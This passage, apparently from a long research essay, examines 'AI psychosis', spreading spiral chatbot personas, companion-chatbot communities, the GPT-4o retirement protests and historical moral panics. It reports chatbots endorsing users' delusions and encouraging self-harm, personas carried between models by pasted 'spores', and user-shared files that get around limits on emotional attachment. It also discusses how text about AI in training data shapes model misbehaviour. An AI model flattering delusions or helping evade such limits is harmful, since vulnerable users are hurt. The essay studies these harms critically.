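A commenter on Lopez's post objected that the users' behaviour can be explained without a parasite. People who think a conscious being is suffering will naturally try to help it, and if they are wrong, this is misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians believe it. Such a description could not explain why people copy the Bible and ignore thousands of other texts.

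Lopez replied that good motives don't settle the matter, since an ant infected with a parasitic fungus might feel happy about it too. She said many users also act out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot has encouraged. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* raises the separate problem that if one model starts most of the cases, it must be doing more than hosting a character that pursues its own ends.

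The critics have the stronger argument about agency. Contagion does not require an agent, since a chain letter has no goals and can still spread widely. A character passes from one person to another only if someone decides to post a text and someone else decides to paste it, and explaining those decisions requires knowing what both people believe. Users' beliefs also matter for prevention, because a user who acts out of pity for a chatbot needs a different conversation from one who enjoys being chosen.

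### Predictions from parasitology

*Persona Parasitology* keeps the comparison to parasites but identifies the parasite as a replicating pattern of information, and treats the persona as only a symptom. A persona could therefore seem kind, or even be kind, while the pattern behind it spreads harmfully. The essay derives testable predictions from the comparison.

First, the essay predicts that distinct variants will develop for different routes of spread, such as long private relationships, public posting and training data. Variants that depend on a continuing relationship should be milder, because they need a user who functions well enough to keep coming back. Second, behaviour that helps the pattern spread, such as sharing seeds and campaigning for AI rights, should last, while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols should change over time. Third, if companies start to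 block these characters, harder-to-detect versions should appear within months. With less confidence, the essay also predicts that harm will split into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between.

According to the essay, selection was probably weak if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, and parasitology would be a poor guide if the same characters spread by several routes at once. Nobody appears to have published a systematic check. In Lopez's first report, users often combined several kinds of project, which is some evidence against the essay's argument, though variants had had little time to specialise.

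The prediction about harm would be hard to test even with good data. Mild private cases are rarely noticed, while severe ones reach doctors and journalists. If observers began looking harder for quiet users, the recorded cases could split into mild and severe even if the characters had not changed. Some of the other predicted changes could also have ordinary causes. For example, spirals might disappear from posts because a new model tends to produce different imagery, or because users have learned that spirals attract ridicule.

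### A slower route through training data

Pollak and colleagues describe how a character could also reach new users who have never seen a post about it. People having an intense experience often feel compelled to write about it, and a chatbot lets them write far more. The most striking texts attract readers, communities form around them, and some of the texts end up in the training data for later models. Those models may then produce the same themes more readily for everyone.

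Such cases would look like shared exposure, even though other people's writing had helped cause them. The process could take months or years, depending on how soon a company trains on the posts. According to Lopez, many of the manifestos were explicitly intended to influence the next generation of models.

Separate findings support parts of this route. Pollak and colleagues cite academics who invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots then presented it to users as a real disorder. A small amount of text can evidently be enough to make chatbots repeat a false claim, although a chatbot that searches the web might find such papers without having been trained on them.

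The closest precedent is Sydney, an erratic character that emerged by accident in Microsoft's Bing search in early 2023. Microsoft soon made it impossible for users to bring Sydney out, but transcripts and articles about it had already spread online and into training data. When Milička and Bednářová told newer models only that they were Sydney, the models could play the part, and one of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reproduced Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. This is only an illustration, since the researchers did not fully analyse the style of the texts. They also had to ask for Sydney by name, whereas the route Pollak and colleagues describe would matter most if spiral personas appeared without users asking for them.

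Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the best causal evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models, small by current standards, on data with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training, like that used by companies to shape a chatbot's behaviour, weakened these effects but did not remove them.

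So text about AI can change how later models act. But Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the share of such text, and they measured misbehaviour in general, not mystical characters. Spiral posts probably make up a tiny part of any company's training data. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* suggests a direct test, which is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral material and one without. If only the first tended to produce spiral personas, the posts would be the cause. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

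### What happened after GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and brought it back for paying users within days, after many of them protested. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would permanently withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it available to developers for the time being through a separate interface. In March 2026, Lopez reported in the CivAI article that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting spiral material since the first removal.

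Lopez attributes the decline largely to the loss of GPT-4o, which would fit the view that the model had been the main cause. But she chose accounts that were active, and some would have gone quiet within seven months anyway. Paying users could also get GPT-4o back for most of that period. Some people stopped for other reasons. One user who had believed for six months that a ChatGPT character might be conscious gave up the idea after Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more persistently skeptical replies about the story.

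The accounts that kept posting show that interest in these characters could outlast the first removal of GPT-4o, sometimes with the help of spores that moved a character to another company's model, but they don't show that new people were still being drawn in. Lopez did find new cases that seemed to have started after 7 August 2025, but she didn't say how many, and no count from after the February retirement appears to have been published. The most informative cases would be people who began using chatbots after the retirement and never used GPT-4o. If their characters appeared only after they pasted someone else's seed, and characters rarely appeared for similar users without a seed, that would be strong evidence of copying.

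## Online groups built around chatbot relationships and recovery

Many people join an online group about chatbots only after they have formed an attachment or an unusual belief in private. The group can then change how the harm develops, even though it did not start it. Similarly, the students with tics in Le Roy formed a social group around symptoms they already had.

Suppose a woman believes that her chatbot loves her and has told nobody. She finds a forum where dozens of people describe the same thing, and the belief stops seeming odd. Her post about a first date with the chatbot gets a few likes and one about a wedding gets hundreds, so she and other readers learn which stories attract attention. When her husband objects, members tell her that he is jealous, and she stops discussing it with him. A different forum could have the opposite effect. Someone who used to believe the same thing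 might show her his own transcripts, full of the phrases her chatbot uses, and suggest that she call her sister.

Agreement within a group can also seem like more evidence than it is. Suppose one chatbot reply leaves the user in Chandra and colleagues' model 60 per cent sure of a false claim. If three forum members then agree with her, and she gives each of them as much weight as the chatbot's reply, her confidence rises to 84 per cent. But if all three got the idea from the same chatbot, their agreement should hardly raise her confidence.

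*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found that other users sometimes legitimised the support a person got from a chatbot and sometimes challenged it.

### A Reddit group for people with AI partners

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is a study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit group with more than 27,000 members. The researchers collected 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to classify them. The percentages below are shares of all these posts, and one post could report several benefits or harms.

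| Reported benefit | Posts | Reported harm | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% | Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Support always available | 11.9% | Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% | Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% | Damaged ties with family and friends | 2.1% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% | Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

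The language model classified 25.4 per cent of posts as showing that the AI relationship had clearly improved the writer's life, and 3.0 per cent as showing that it had clearly worsened it. These figures are weak evidence about the typical member and even weaker evidence about the typical chatbot user. More than two-thirds of the posts gave no basis for an overall judgement, and people who were harmed may have left or never posted. The sample also included only top-ranked Reddit posts, so the ratio partly reflects which stories members favour. A second language model's classifications matched the first's only moderately well.

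Members sought validation in 28.5 per cent of the posts and offered each other support in 18.6 per cent, but warned others about risks in only 1.9 per cent. One member, who relied on a chatbot to avoid self-harm, admitted they were perhaps "seeking the echo chamber".

Some posts suggest that members pick up behaviour from each other. About a quarter of the discussions of ChatGPT relationships contained practical guidance, including files designed to get around OpenAI's limits on emotional attachment. One person who had started wearing a ring for an AI partner thought the reason was perhaps "just the topic of discussion for the day". Another was in love with a chatbot and wondered how other members had got theirs to agree to a relationship. In both cases, the attachment seems to have come first, and the group seems to have influenced how far it went.

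Members' accounts also suggest that their relationships usually began through using the chatbot itself. Of all the posts, 10.2 per cent described a relationship that developed unintentionally, most often while the person was using the chatbot for practical tasks, and 6.5 per cent described one they had sought. However, Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that newcomers' introductions tend to follow a script in which the person falls in love unexpectedly. Some members may therefore have learned to describe their relationships that way.

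The group's rules probably limit the spread of some beliefs. Moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, and members must write at least 95 per cent of each post themselves, except in designated threads. Both rules would keep out most of the material users share about spiral personas. But the ban also prevents sceptics from arguing that a member's AI partner has no feelings, and people who want to discuss AI consciousness have to go elsewhere.

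Hostility from outsiders may push people with AI companions further away. In interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), participants said they preferred private or invite-only forums because public ones exposed them to harassment. One said that people who bring up "emergent behaviour" on Reddit are often told they are mentally ill. Insults meant to discourage this belief can drive people into groups with fewer sceptics. Hostile posts can also make more people aware of such groups. One member discovered r/MyBoyfriendIsAI through a hateful post about it and felt relieved to find similar people.

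Activity in these groups is a poor guide to how many people are attached to a chatbot. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45 per cent were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment.

### Changes after people join

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared what 1,984 Reddit users posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a group for Replika, a companion chatbot. These users had all written about "my Replika". The researchers matched them with similar users who had posted about general chatbots, voice assistants or neither.

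Software flagged language typical of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. All three kinds of language increased more among the Replika users than in any of the comparison groups. Suicidal language increased by roughly 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more, depending on the comparison group.

This result is consistent with companion chatbots or their communities making some people worse, but it can't separate the effect of one from the other. The researchers used a person's first post in a Replika group as the starting point, and many people had presumably used the chatbot for some time before posting. A bereavement or a break-up could also have led someone both to join and to write more about loneliness. People are also more likely to write about loneliness in a group for discussing feelings, even if they feel no worse than before. Matching people on their earlier posts reduces these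 problems, but it can't account for a crisis that began the week someone joined.

### Grief and protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as grief for a friend or partner, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such grief was.

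Lai also found that 52 per cent of posts describing the change as forced or imposed demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. The 52 per cent figure is imprecise because only 31 posts described the change that way. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups, which suggests that grief and protest had partly different causes.

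The campaign to keep GPT-4o lasted well beyond August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Posting rose sharply when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, rose again after the company announced in January that it would retire the model, and peaked around the retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship and 29 per cent cited users' rights.

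This timing suggests that many people were reacting to the same loss. The range of languages also suggests this, because people who post in different languages are less likely to have read each other's posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English-speaking user who felt the loss of a companion, though the researchers chose these comments for clarity, not to show how common such feelings were.

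*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It studied 19 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. It analysed 7.1 million posts and comments in the related Reddit groups, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To allow for wider trends, it also tracked groups about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

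After an average change, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose immediately by 10 per cent and the odds of suicidal language by 11.5 per cent, though the second estimate is uncertain (95 per cent interval from a 1 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise). Changes that removed or restricted part of the relationship, such as the withdrawal of GPT-4o, had a clearer effect, raising the odds of suicidal language by 46 per cent more than other changes did (interval 10 to 91 per cent).

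An immediate jump like this fits a loss that many people felt at once better than it fits distress spreading from person to person. Stressed language also rose immediately, then tended to fade. One result does resemble contagion, which is that depressed language increased by about 1.4 per cent a day after changes the company had announced poorly, relative to changes it had announced well. However, the interval for this estimate included the possibility of no difference.

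The jump does not rule out contagion, because Reddit users can read and answer each other within minutes. It also does not prove that anyone became more ill, because the share of distressed posts would rise if members who were already distressed posted more often after a change. Do and colleagues mostly chose changes that had provoked documented complaints, so the average product update probably has a smaller effect.

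The protest must have spread between people, since a user has to see a hashtag before using it. Some of the vocabulary may have spread this way too. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". They could have chosen these words independently after using the same new model, or some could have read that GPT-5 was cold and then noticed coldness in its replies.

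The grief probably came largely from a shared loss, while the campaign gave people a common language and a reason to keep posting. Nobody appears to have measured whether reading about other people's grief deepened or prolonged the readers' own. Wu left out replies and reposts, and Lai included replies but did not trace who had read whose posts. A shared loss can also create the conditions for later contagion by bringing people together. The member who found r/MyBoyfriendIsAI through a hateful post did so while OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.

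### Kendra Hilty and her audience

In early August 2025, Kendra Hilty posted a series of TikTok videos about deciding to stop seeing a psychiatrist she had developed romantic feelings for. McNamara (2025), in *Digging into a toxic TikTok fixation*, counted 25 videos and reported that Hilty supported her interpretation of events with comments she attributed to her therapist and to ChatGPT, which she called Henry. Hilty said the psychiatrist knew about her feelings and kept her as a patient. Know Your Meme's *TikToker Kendra Hilty in Love With Her Psychiatrist Story* adds that she believed he had manipulated her.

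IBTimes UK reported that Hilty sometimes read chatbot messages aloud during livestreams and that a second chatbot called her "the Oracle". Viewers could therefore respond to replies that a chatbot user normally reads alone. Each video had between 1 million and 4.7 million views, according to the Daily Dot. One commenter told her that Henry existed only to reinforce her beliefs, and another begged her to research "AI-induced psychosis". She turned off comments on most of the videos, and people posted reaction videos instead, including one by a psychiatrist. Nobody can diagnose Hilty from videos and press coverage. She said that she was not experiencing psychosis, the Daily Dot reported.

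Many viewers expressed doubt, but they were strangers doing so in public, often with ridicule, so she had little reason to trust them. They also gave her attention, which can encourage someone to continue whether or not viewers agree. Public information can't establish whether the doubt or the attention affected what she believed or what the chatbots wrote.

The series' effect on its audience is also unclear. Most of the reported reactions were arguments about Hilty rather than imitations of her, and some commenters tried to talk her out of relying on Henry. The series is therefore better evidence that disputes over "AI psychosis" can spread than that beliefs can spread.

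### The Human Line Project's support group

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project after a relative was hospitalized following a crisis involving ChatGPT. In *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, Patriquin dates the launch to the end of March 2025. Brisson looked for similar stories on Reddit and messaged about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and six of their accounts involved a death or a hospital stay, according to WAER (2026). These accounts can't be used to estimate how often chatbot use ends so badly, because Brisson was looking for people who had already described serious trouble.

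The support group later moved to Discord, a group chat platform, and had about 200 members by January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). Some had been through what members call a "spiral", and others were relatives or friends of people who had. Someone tempted to return to a chatbot can talk to a member on Discord at any hour. The group also holds four video meetings a week, which The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* compares to Alcoholics Anonymous. After defenders of AI disrupted early versions of the group, it began to vet new members.

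Allan Brooks, a moderator who went through a spiral himself, told Futurism's *Reality Check* that the group is a "safety net" for people dealing with the consequences and also tries to help people who are still deluded break free.

There are good reasons to think the group could do both. In its early days, members spent much of their time reading chat transcripts and learning how language models work. A man who thinks his chatbot has chosen him for a mission may find that a stranger's chatbot used almost the same words, which is strong evidence that he was not chosen. The group also brings affected people and relatives together, whereas a companion forum might treat a sceptical relative as an opponent. Doubt may be easier to accept from someone who has held a similar belief than from a hostile commenter.

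The only evidence that the group helps comes from its members and moderators. No study appears to have compared members' recovery with that of similar people outside the group. Many members had probably begun to doubt the chatbot before they joined, and some would have recovered anyway with time or treatment, as Ms. A did after her first episode. People who found the group unhelpful may have left without telling a reporter.

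Recovery groups can also put pressure on their members. The Human Line Project works with lawyers on lawsuits against AI companies and connects willing members with journalists. A newcomer who hears many members blame everything on the chatbot might give too little weight to mania, drugs or lost sleep, and so miss a reason to see a doctor. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the moderators make clear that the group does not replace professional help.

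Researchers could test the group's effect by following newcomers for several months and tracking how firmly they hold their beliefs, how well they sleep and how often they see friends and family. They would also need to track similar people who had not joined. Assigning people to the group at random would give a clearer answer, but making someone in crisis wait for support would be hard to justify.

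## How reports can grow faster than the harm

Reports of a harm can multiply while the harm stays the same. Sociologists call some of these episodes moral panics, in which public alarm about a group or practice is out of proportion to the measured threat. The idea helps in judging coverage of "AI psychosis", but people also use it to dismiss complaints that turn out to be right.

*Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) made the term "moral panic" famous with a study of the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose disturbances at English seaside resorts alarmed Britain in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, the media stereotype a group or condition as a threat to society's values. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The alarm then fades, though it sometimes leads to new laws.

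In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen shows how a weak explanation can take hold during such an episode. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, near Liverpool. The trial judge suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers suggested that the boys had seen the horror film *Child's Play 3*. Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies. Four months later, a senior police officer revealed that checks on the boys' homes and the families' rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it.

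In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) summarises five features of a moral panic that the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed in 1994.

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as "folk devils", Cohen's name for the villains of a panic.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportionality: people exaggerate how common the conduct is or how much danger it poses.
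- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and can fade just as fast.

Garland thinks this list leaves out two features of a moral panic. People question their society's values, and they treat the problem as a symptom of some wider decline.

### Alarms about new technology

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses Preston's work to introduce a four-stage cycle.

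The cycle starts when people see a new technology as a force that affects everyone in the same way, and blame it for an existing social problem. Politicians win attention by taking up the cause, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they begin again with crude questions, such as whether the technology causes aggression or depression. They take years to reach better questions about which users and which content matter. By then a newer technology has arrived, and the cycle restarts.

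In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in restrictions on their content. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and music lyrics instead.

Orben's cycle describes how people react to technologies, so it can't show whether a particular technology is dangerous. Radio is also a weaker comparison for chatbots than for most inventions, because a chatbot answers its user.

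### Seattle's windscreens

In the spring of 1954, drivers in Washington State began to find small pits in their windscreens. On 14 April, The Oregon Statesman's *Windshield Cracking Spreads To 3rd County in Washington* (1954) reported at least 500 damaged cars in several communities north of Seattle. The reports reached Seattle the next day, with three damaged cars at one junction at six in the evening and a report from another street at nine. Soon people were waving down patrolmen to show them the damage, according to Seattle Met's *What Pitted Seattle's Glass* (2020). People suspected vandals at first, then cosmic rays, sand-flea eggs and fallout from hydrogen bomb tests.

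WGBH's *The Windshield Pitting Mystery of 1954* (2015) reports that officials examined 15,000 cars across the state and found damage on more than 3,000. New reports had abruptly stopped by 17 April. The police crime laboratory blamed hooliganism for 5 per cent of the reports and "public hysteria" for the rest.

The age of the cars was the best clue. Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008) reports that most of the pits were in older windscreens, and that new cars on dealers' lots had none. Fallout would have damaged new and old cars alike, so the pits had probably built up over years of ordinary driving, and people had only just started looking for them.

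"Hysteria" is a little unfair to the drivers, because the pits in their windscreens were real. They were wrong about when the pits had appeared and what had caused them. People reporting harm from chatbots could make the same mistake. If a family reads about "AI psychosis" and then reports a delusion that an uncle had two years ago, a chart of cases by date of report will show an old harm as new. Unlike windscreens, chat logs carry dates, which can help establish when the harm happened.

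### The Pokémon broadcast

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with flashing lights. About 700 children were soon in hospital, some with seizures from photosensitive epilepsy. After the news covered this, the number of children with reported symptoms rose above 12,000.

Benjamin Radford and the sociologist Robert Bartholomew argued in *Pokémon contagion* (2001) that most of these children had a mass psychogenic illness, set off by dramatic reports of a small number of genuine seizures. Radford adds in *Cartoon Seizures* that accounts of thousands of affected children appeared only after the coverage, and after the children had had a chance to alarm one another at school.

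An estimated 7 million children were watching, and about one person in 5,000 is susceptible to such seizures, so roughly 1,400 of the viewers would have been susceptible. Several hundred real seizures would therefore be unsurprising, but 12,000 would far exceed the number of susceptible viewers.

According to *Dennō Senshi Porygon*, Japan's health ministry reported that 10.4 per cent of viewers had some kind of symptom, and a survey in Saitama Prefecture found symptoms such as headaches and dizziness in about one child in 20. If either share held for all 7 million viewers, hundreds of thousands of children felt unwell, far more than the 12,000 reported. The lights may have made many children mildly ill, few of whom told anyone, or the surveys may have picked up ordinary headaches that families remembered because of the news. Surveying children who had not watched the episode would have helped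 to separate these explanations. The news coverage probably accounts for many of the 12,000 reports, but without that comparison nobody can say how many.

### "The War of the Worlds"

The media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow say it is a myth that Americans across the country panicked and fled their homes when Orson Welles broadcast a radio play about a Martian invasion on 30 October 1938 (PBS, *The legend of the War of the Worlds*). A ratings service found that only 2 per cent of the people it surveyed were listening. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate that fewer than 50 people, in a country of about 130 million, were frightened enough to run outside. Some of them may have been reacting to anxious phone calls rather than to the play.

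Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic, since radio was a growing competitor, and Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated ‘War of the Worlds’ panic* summarises the argument that they did so for this reason. But the broadcaster, CBS, had a motive to play it down. Snopes quotes a CBS executive who concluded from the network's own survey that those who heard the play took it as a prank. Better evidence comes from the *Long Island Daily Press*, a newspaper that telephoned 50 people that evening. Four were listening and none was upset, according to Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*. Four listeners are too few to rule out that some people elsewhere were frightened, but their reactions are hard to reconcile with a mass panic.

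This "panic" existed almost entirely in reports about it. Coverage of chatbot harms has a firmer basis, because researchers have read logs in which chatbots endorse delusions. But the motives on each side are similar. A dramatic case attracts readers, while an AI company benefits if people think such cases are rare or have other causes.

### The Blue Whale challenge

In May 2016 the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* described an online game in which "curators" set teenagers 50 tasks over 50 days, ending with suicide. According to the BBC, the article suggested that 130 children might have died because of such groups in six months, and a regional governor compared the game to the Islamic State group. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How A Teenager's Suicide Sparked Panic Over "Blue Whale" Online Communities* reports that the newspaper's publisher later said the figure came from networks of parents.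 Radio Free Europe investigated and found no suicide that it could definitively link to these groups (Snopes).

The authorities suspected one man of complicity in 15 suicides. According to Zeus News, his lawyer told reporters that only one case was still under investigation and that the newspaper article had created pressure to act. A court later convicted the man of inciting teenagers to suicide, so the story had some basis, but that conviction falls far short of confirming 130 deaths.

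The coverage also changed the groups. Teenagers had joined them for a thrill, much as they might try a Ouija board. According to New East Archive, it was only after the first article appeared that members began to describe the challenge the way journalists had. Those descriptions would have seemed to confirm the coverage to a reporter who visited the groups later.

Stories about chatbot "spirals" could likewise shape how people describe their own experiences. Accounts written before those stories appeared are therefore better evidence of a common pattern than later ones.

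### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) is the most detailed account of the coverage. Hudon, a Montreal psychiatrist, and two colleagues searched Google News for English and French articles about specific people whose mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. Of the 214 articles they screened, 71 qualified, and these described 36 cases. American outlets published 48 of the 71 articles. ChatGPT featured in 51 articles and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in 10.

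The researchers could classify the outcome in 61 articles. The outcome was suicide in 35 of these (57 per cent) and a psychiatric hospital stay in 12 (20 per cent). Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 concerned a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults.

Hudon's abstract refers to 61 cases, but these are 61 articles about only 36 cases. A widely covered death therefore counts once for each article about it. Suppose newspapers publish 20 articles about one suicide and one article about each of 15 hospital stays. Suicide would account for 57 per cent of the articles but only 6 per cent of the cases. The real difference is probably smaller, but the published percentages can't show how large it is.

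The search also favoured articles about suicide, since the extra queries included "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide". Lawsuits probably skewed the coverage towards suicide too. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Families are more likely to sue over a death than over a crisis the person survived, and a lawsuit gives journalists named people, documents and chat transcripts to work with.

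The table shows what kind of evidence each of the 61 articles mainly relied on and how it described the chatbot's role.

| Main evidence | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | Other or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| Family testimony | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Several sources | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
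| Police or medical records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 61 |

Most journalists worded their claims with some care. More than half of the articles used "alleged", and only five said that a chatbot had caused the harm. Only one of those five relied mainly on chat logs. But the explanations were much more one-sided. Of 61 articles, 45 attributed the harm mainly to the AI system's behaviour, and only 4 of all 71 explicitly mentioned another possible cause. In 38 articles, the person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown, so a reader could easily miss an earlier illness.

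Chat logs are better evidence than the Bulger newspapers had because they record what a chatbot told someone, though they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, Hudon cites an estimate that about 64 per cent of American teenagers use chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, roughly 64 per cent of the teenagers who died by suicide would still have used one. At the rate of 116 suicides a month among 10- to 17-year-olds in the years before *13 Reasons Why*, that would be about 74 a month. Journalists could therefore report many more deaths of chatbot users without any rise in suicides. A log in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is much stronger evidence of harm than the fact that the person used one.

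The review concludes that severe outcomes "appear rare". That may be true, but news articles can't establish it because they don't show how many people were harmed or how many used chatbots safely. Hudon is more careful in Open Forum, writing that there is no reliable estimate of how often such harms occur or whether they are increasing.

### A label that keeps stretching

Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets called "AI psychosis". When the label is used this loosely, the number of cases given it will rise as more people use chatbots. Suppose that every year a clinic sees 100 people with a first psychosis, and that a chatbot set off the illness in one of them. In the first year, 20 of the 100 patients use chatbots, and a few years later 60 do. If doctors label every patient who uses a chatbot, the yearly count of "AI psychosis" triples, even though chatbots still set off only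 one illness a year.

In this example, the share of labelled patients whose illness really began with a chatbot also falls, from 5 per cent to under 2 per cent. Torous worries about this too, and told Harvard that such people's stories are "getting drowned out". A sceptic who examined a few labelled patients at random would probably find that all of them were ill for other reasons, and might conclude that the harm was invented.

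The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* describes a California lawyer who became ill after marathon sessions with ChatGPT. He had a documented history of "temporary psychosis", and his wife recognised the signs. The article concludes that his old illness had returned and that the chatbot was only the setting. It is right that the case is poor evidence that chatbots drive healthy people mad. But an earlier episode doesn't show that he would have relapsed that month anyway. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake every night. In that case, the chatbot would have done harm without being the original cause of the illness.

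Torous would rather ask whether AI was the catalyst in each case. That would keep the label from broadening, but counting only those cases would miss relapses like this one. Doctors could avoid both problems by recording the chatbot's suspected role in every case. They would also need to record suicides separately, since most of the coded articles in Hudon's review concern suicide, and a suicidal crisis need not involve psychosis.

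### Whether the coverage is a moral panic

Hudon's team judged 29 of the 71 headlines about "AI psychosis" alarmist, and calls for regulation appeared in 51 of the 60 articles with information on that point.

Much of the hostility is aimed at AI companies, which are an unusual target for a panic because they are powerful. Cohen argued that a successful panic needs a "suitable enemy" with little power, and he thought the British police were too powerful to fill that role after the racist murder of Stephen Lawrence. Users are easier to denounce, and some have been ridiculed or accused of madness, but most of the articles present the affected person as a victim.

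Consensus is weak. Psychiatrists disagree about how often chatbots cause psychosis, and The American Spectator calls the alarm a repeat of an old pattern. The articles Hudon reviewed show more agreement, with companies more likely to announce safety updates (27 of 60) than to deny or dispute the account (4 of 60). The lack of consensus may not mean much, however. Garland thinks unified reactions have become rare because many more people can now answer back in public. *Social media and moral panics* (2020) argues that social media still make panics more likely, partly by giving people a place to stage moral disputes.

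The alarm began suddenly, as far as the review can show. All 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. Part of this clustering may come from how Google ranks news, because the researchers screened only the first 100 results for each query. The period is also too short to show whether attention later faded, and lawsuits can keep a story in the news for years.

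A reaction is a moral panic only if it is out of proportion to the harm, and this is the hardest feature to establish. In Cohen's example, talk of a country "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion if about 200 people a year make false claims. Nobody has an equivalent figure for chatbot harms, but particular claims about them can still be out of proportion. For instance, the coverage does not justify calling "AI psychosis" an epidemic, because 36 cases with no denominator are not enough evidence of one.

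Garland also distinguishes moral panics from fears about material hazards, such as nuclear accidents. Much of the chatbot coverage is closer to the second kind, since it focuses on whether a product is safe and what its maker should change. Some writers do treat chatbots as a sign of moral decline. The American Spectator, despite its complaints about panic, links the problem to collapsing institutions and a society that outsources its thinking.

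The coverage shows concern, a sudden start and some hostility, but little consensus, and it is unclear whether the coverage is proportionate to the harm. It is therefore too early to call the coverage as a whole a "moral panic", even though the reporting exaggerates how much of the harm is fatal and neglects other causes.

### When an early alarm is right

Early alarms based on anecdotes sometimes turn out to be correct. Hudon gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Reports of affected infants came before epidemiologists had confirmed the link, and the disaster led to modern systems for monitoring the safety of medicines.

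The American Spectator lists the printing press, the telephone, television and video games as technologies that people wrongly feared. Neither this list nor a case like thalidomide, where the alarm was justified, shows how often alarms are false. People also tend to remember mistaken fears as funny and forget that correct warnings were once controversial.

A panic can also form around a real harm. Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened. Garland makes a similar point by contrasting two alarms about children. Claims of satanic ritual abuse in Britain in the early 1990s seem to have had no basis. But ordinary child abuse was common and serious, and would have led to new controls even without exaggerated reporting. Both alarms involved frightening stories and moral outrage, so no one could have judged from the tone of the coverage which harm was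 real.

Experts on exaggeration can also misjudge which problems are exaggerated. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown when he set out to show the same about online child pornography. He found instead that it was a substantial and neglected problem.

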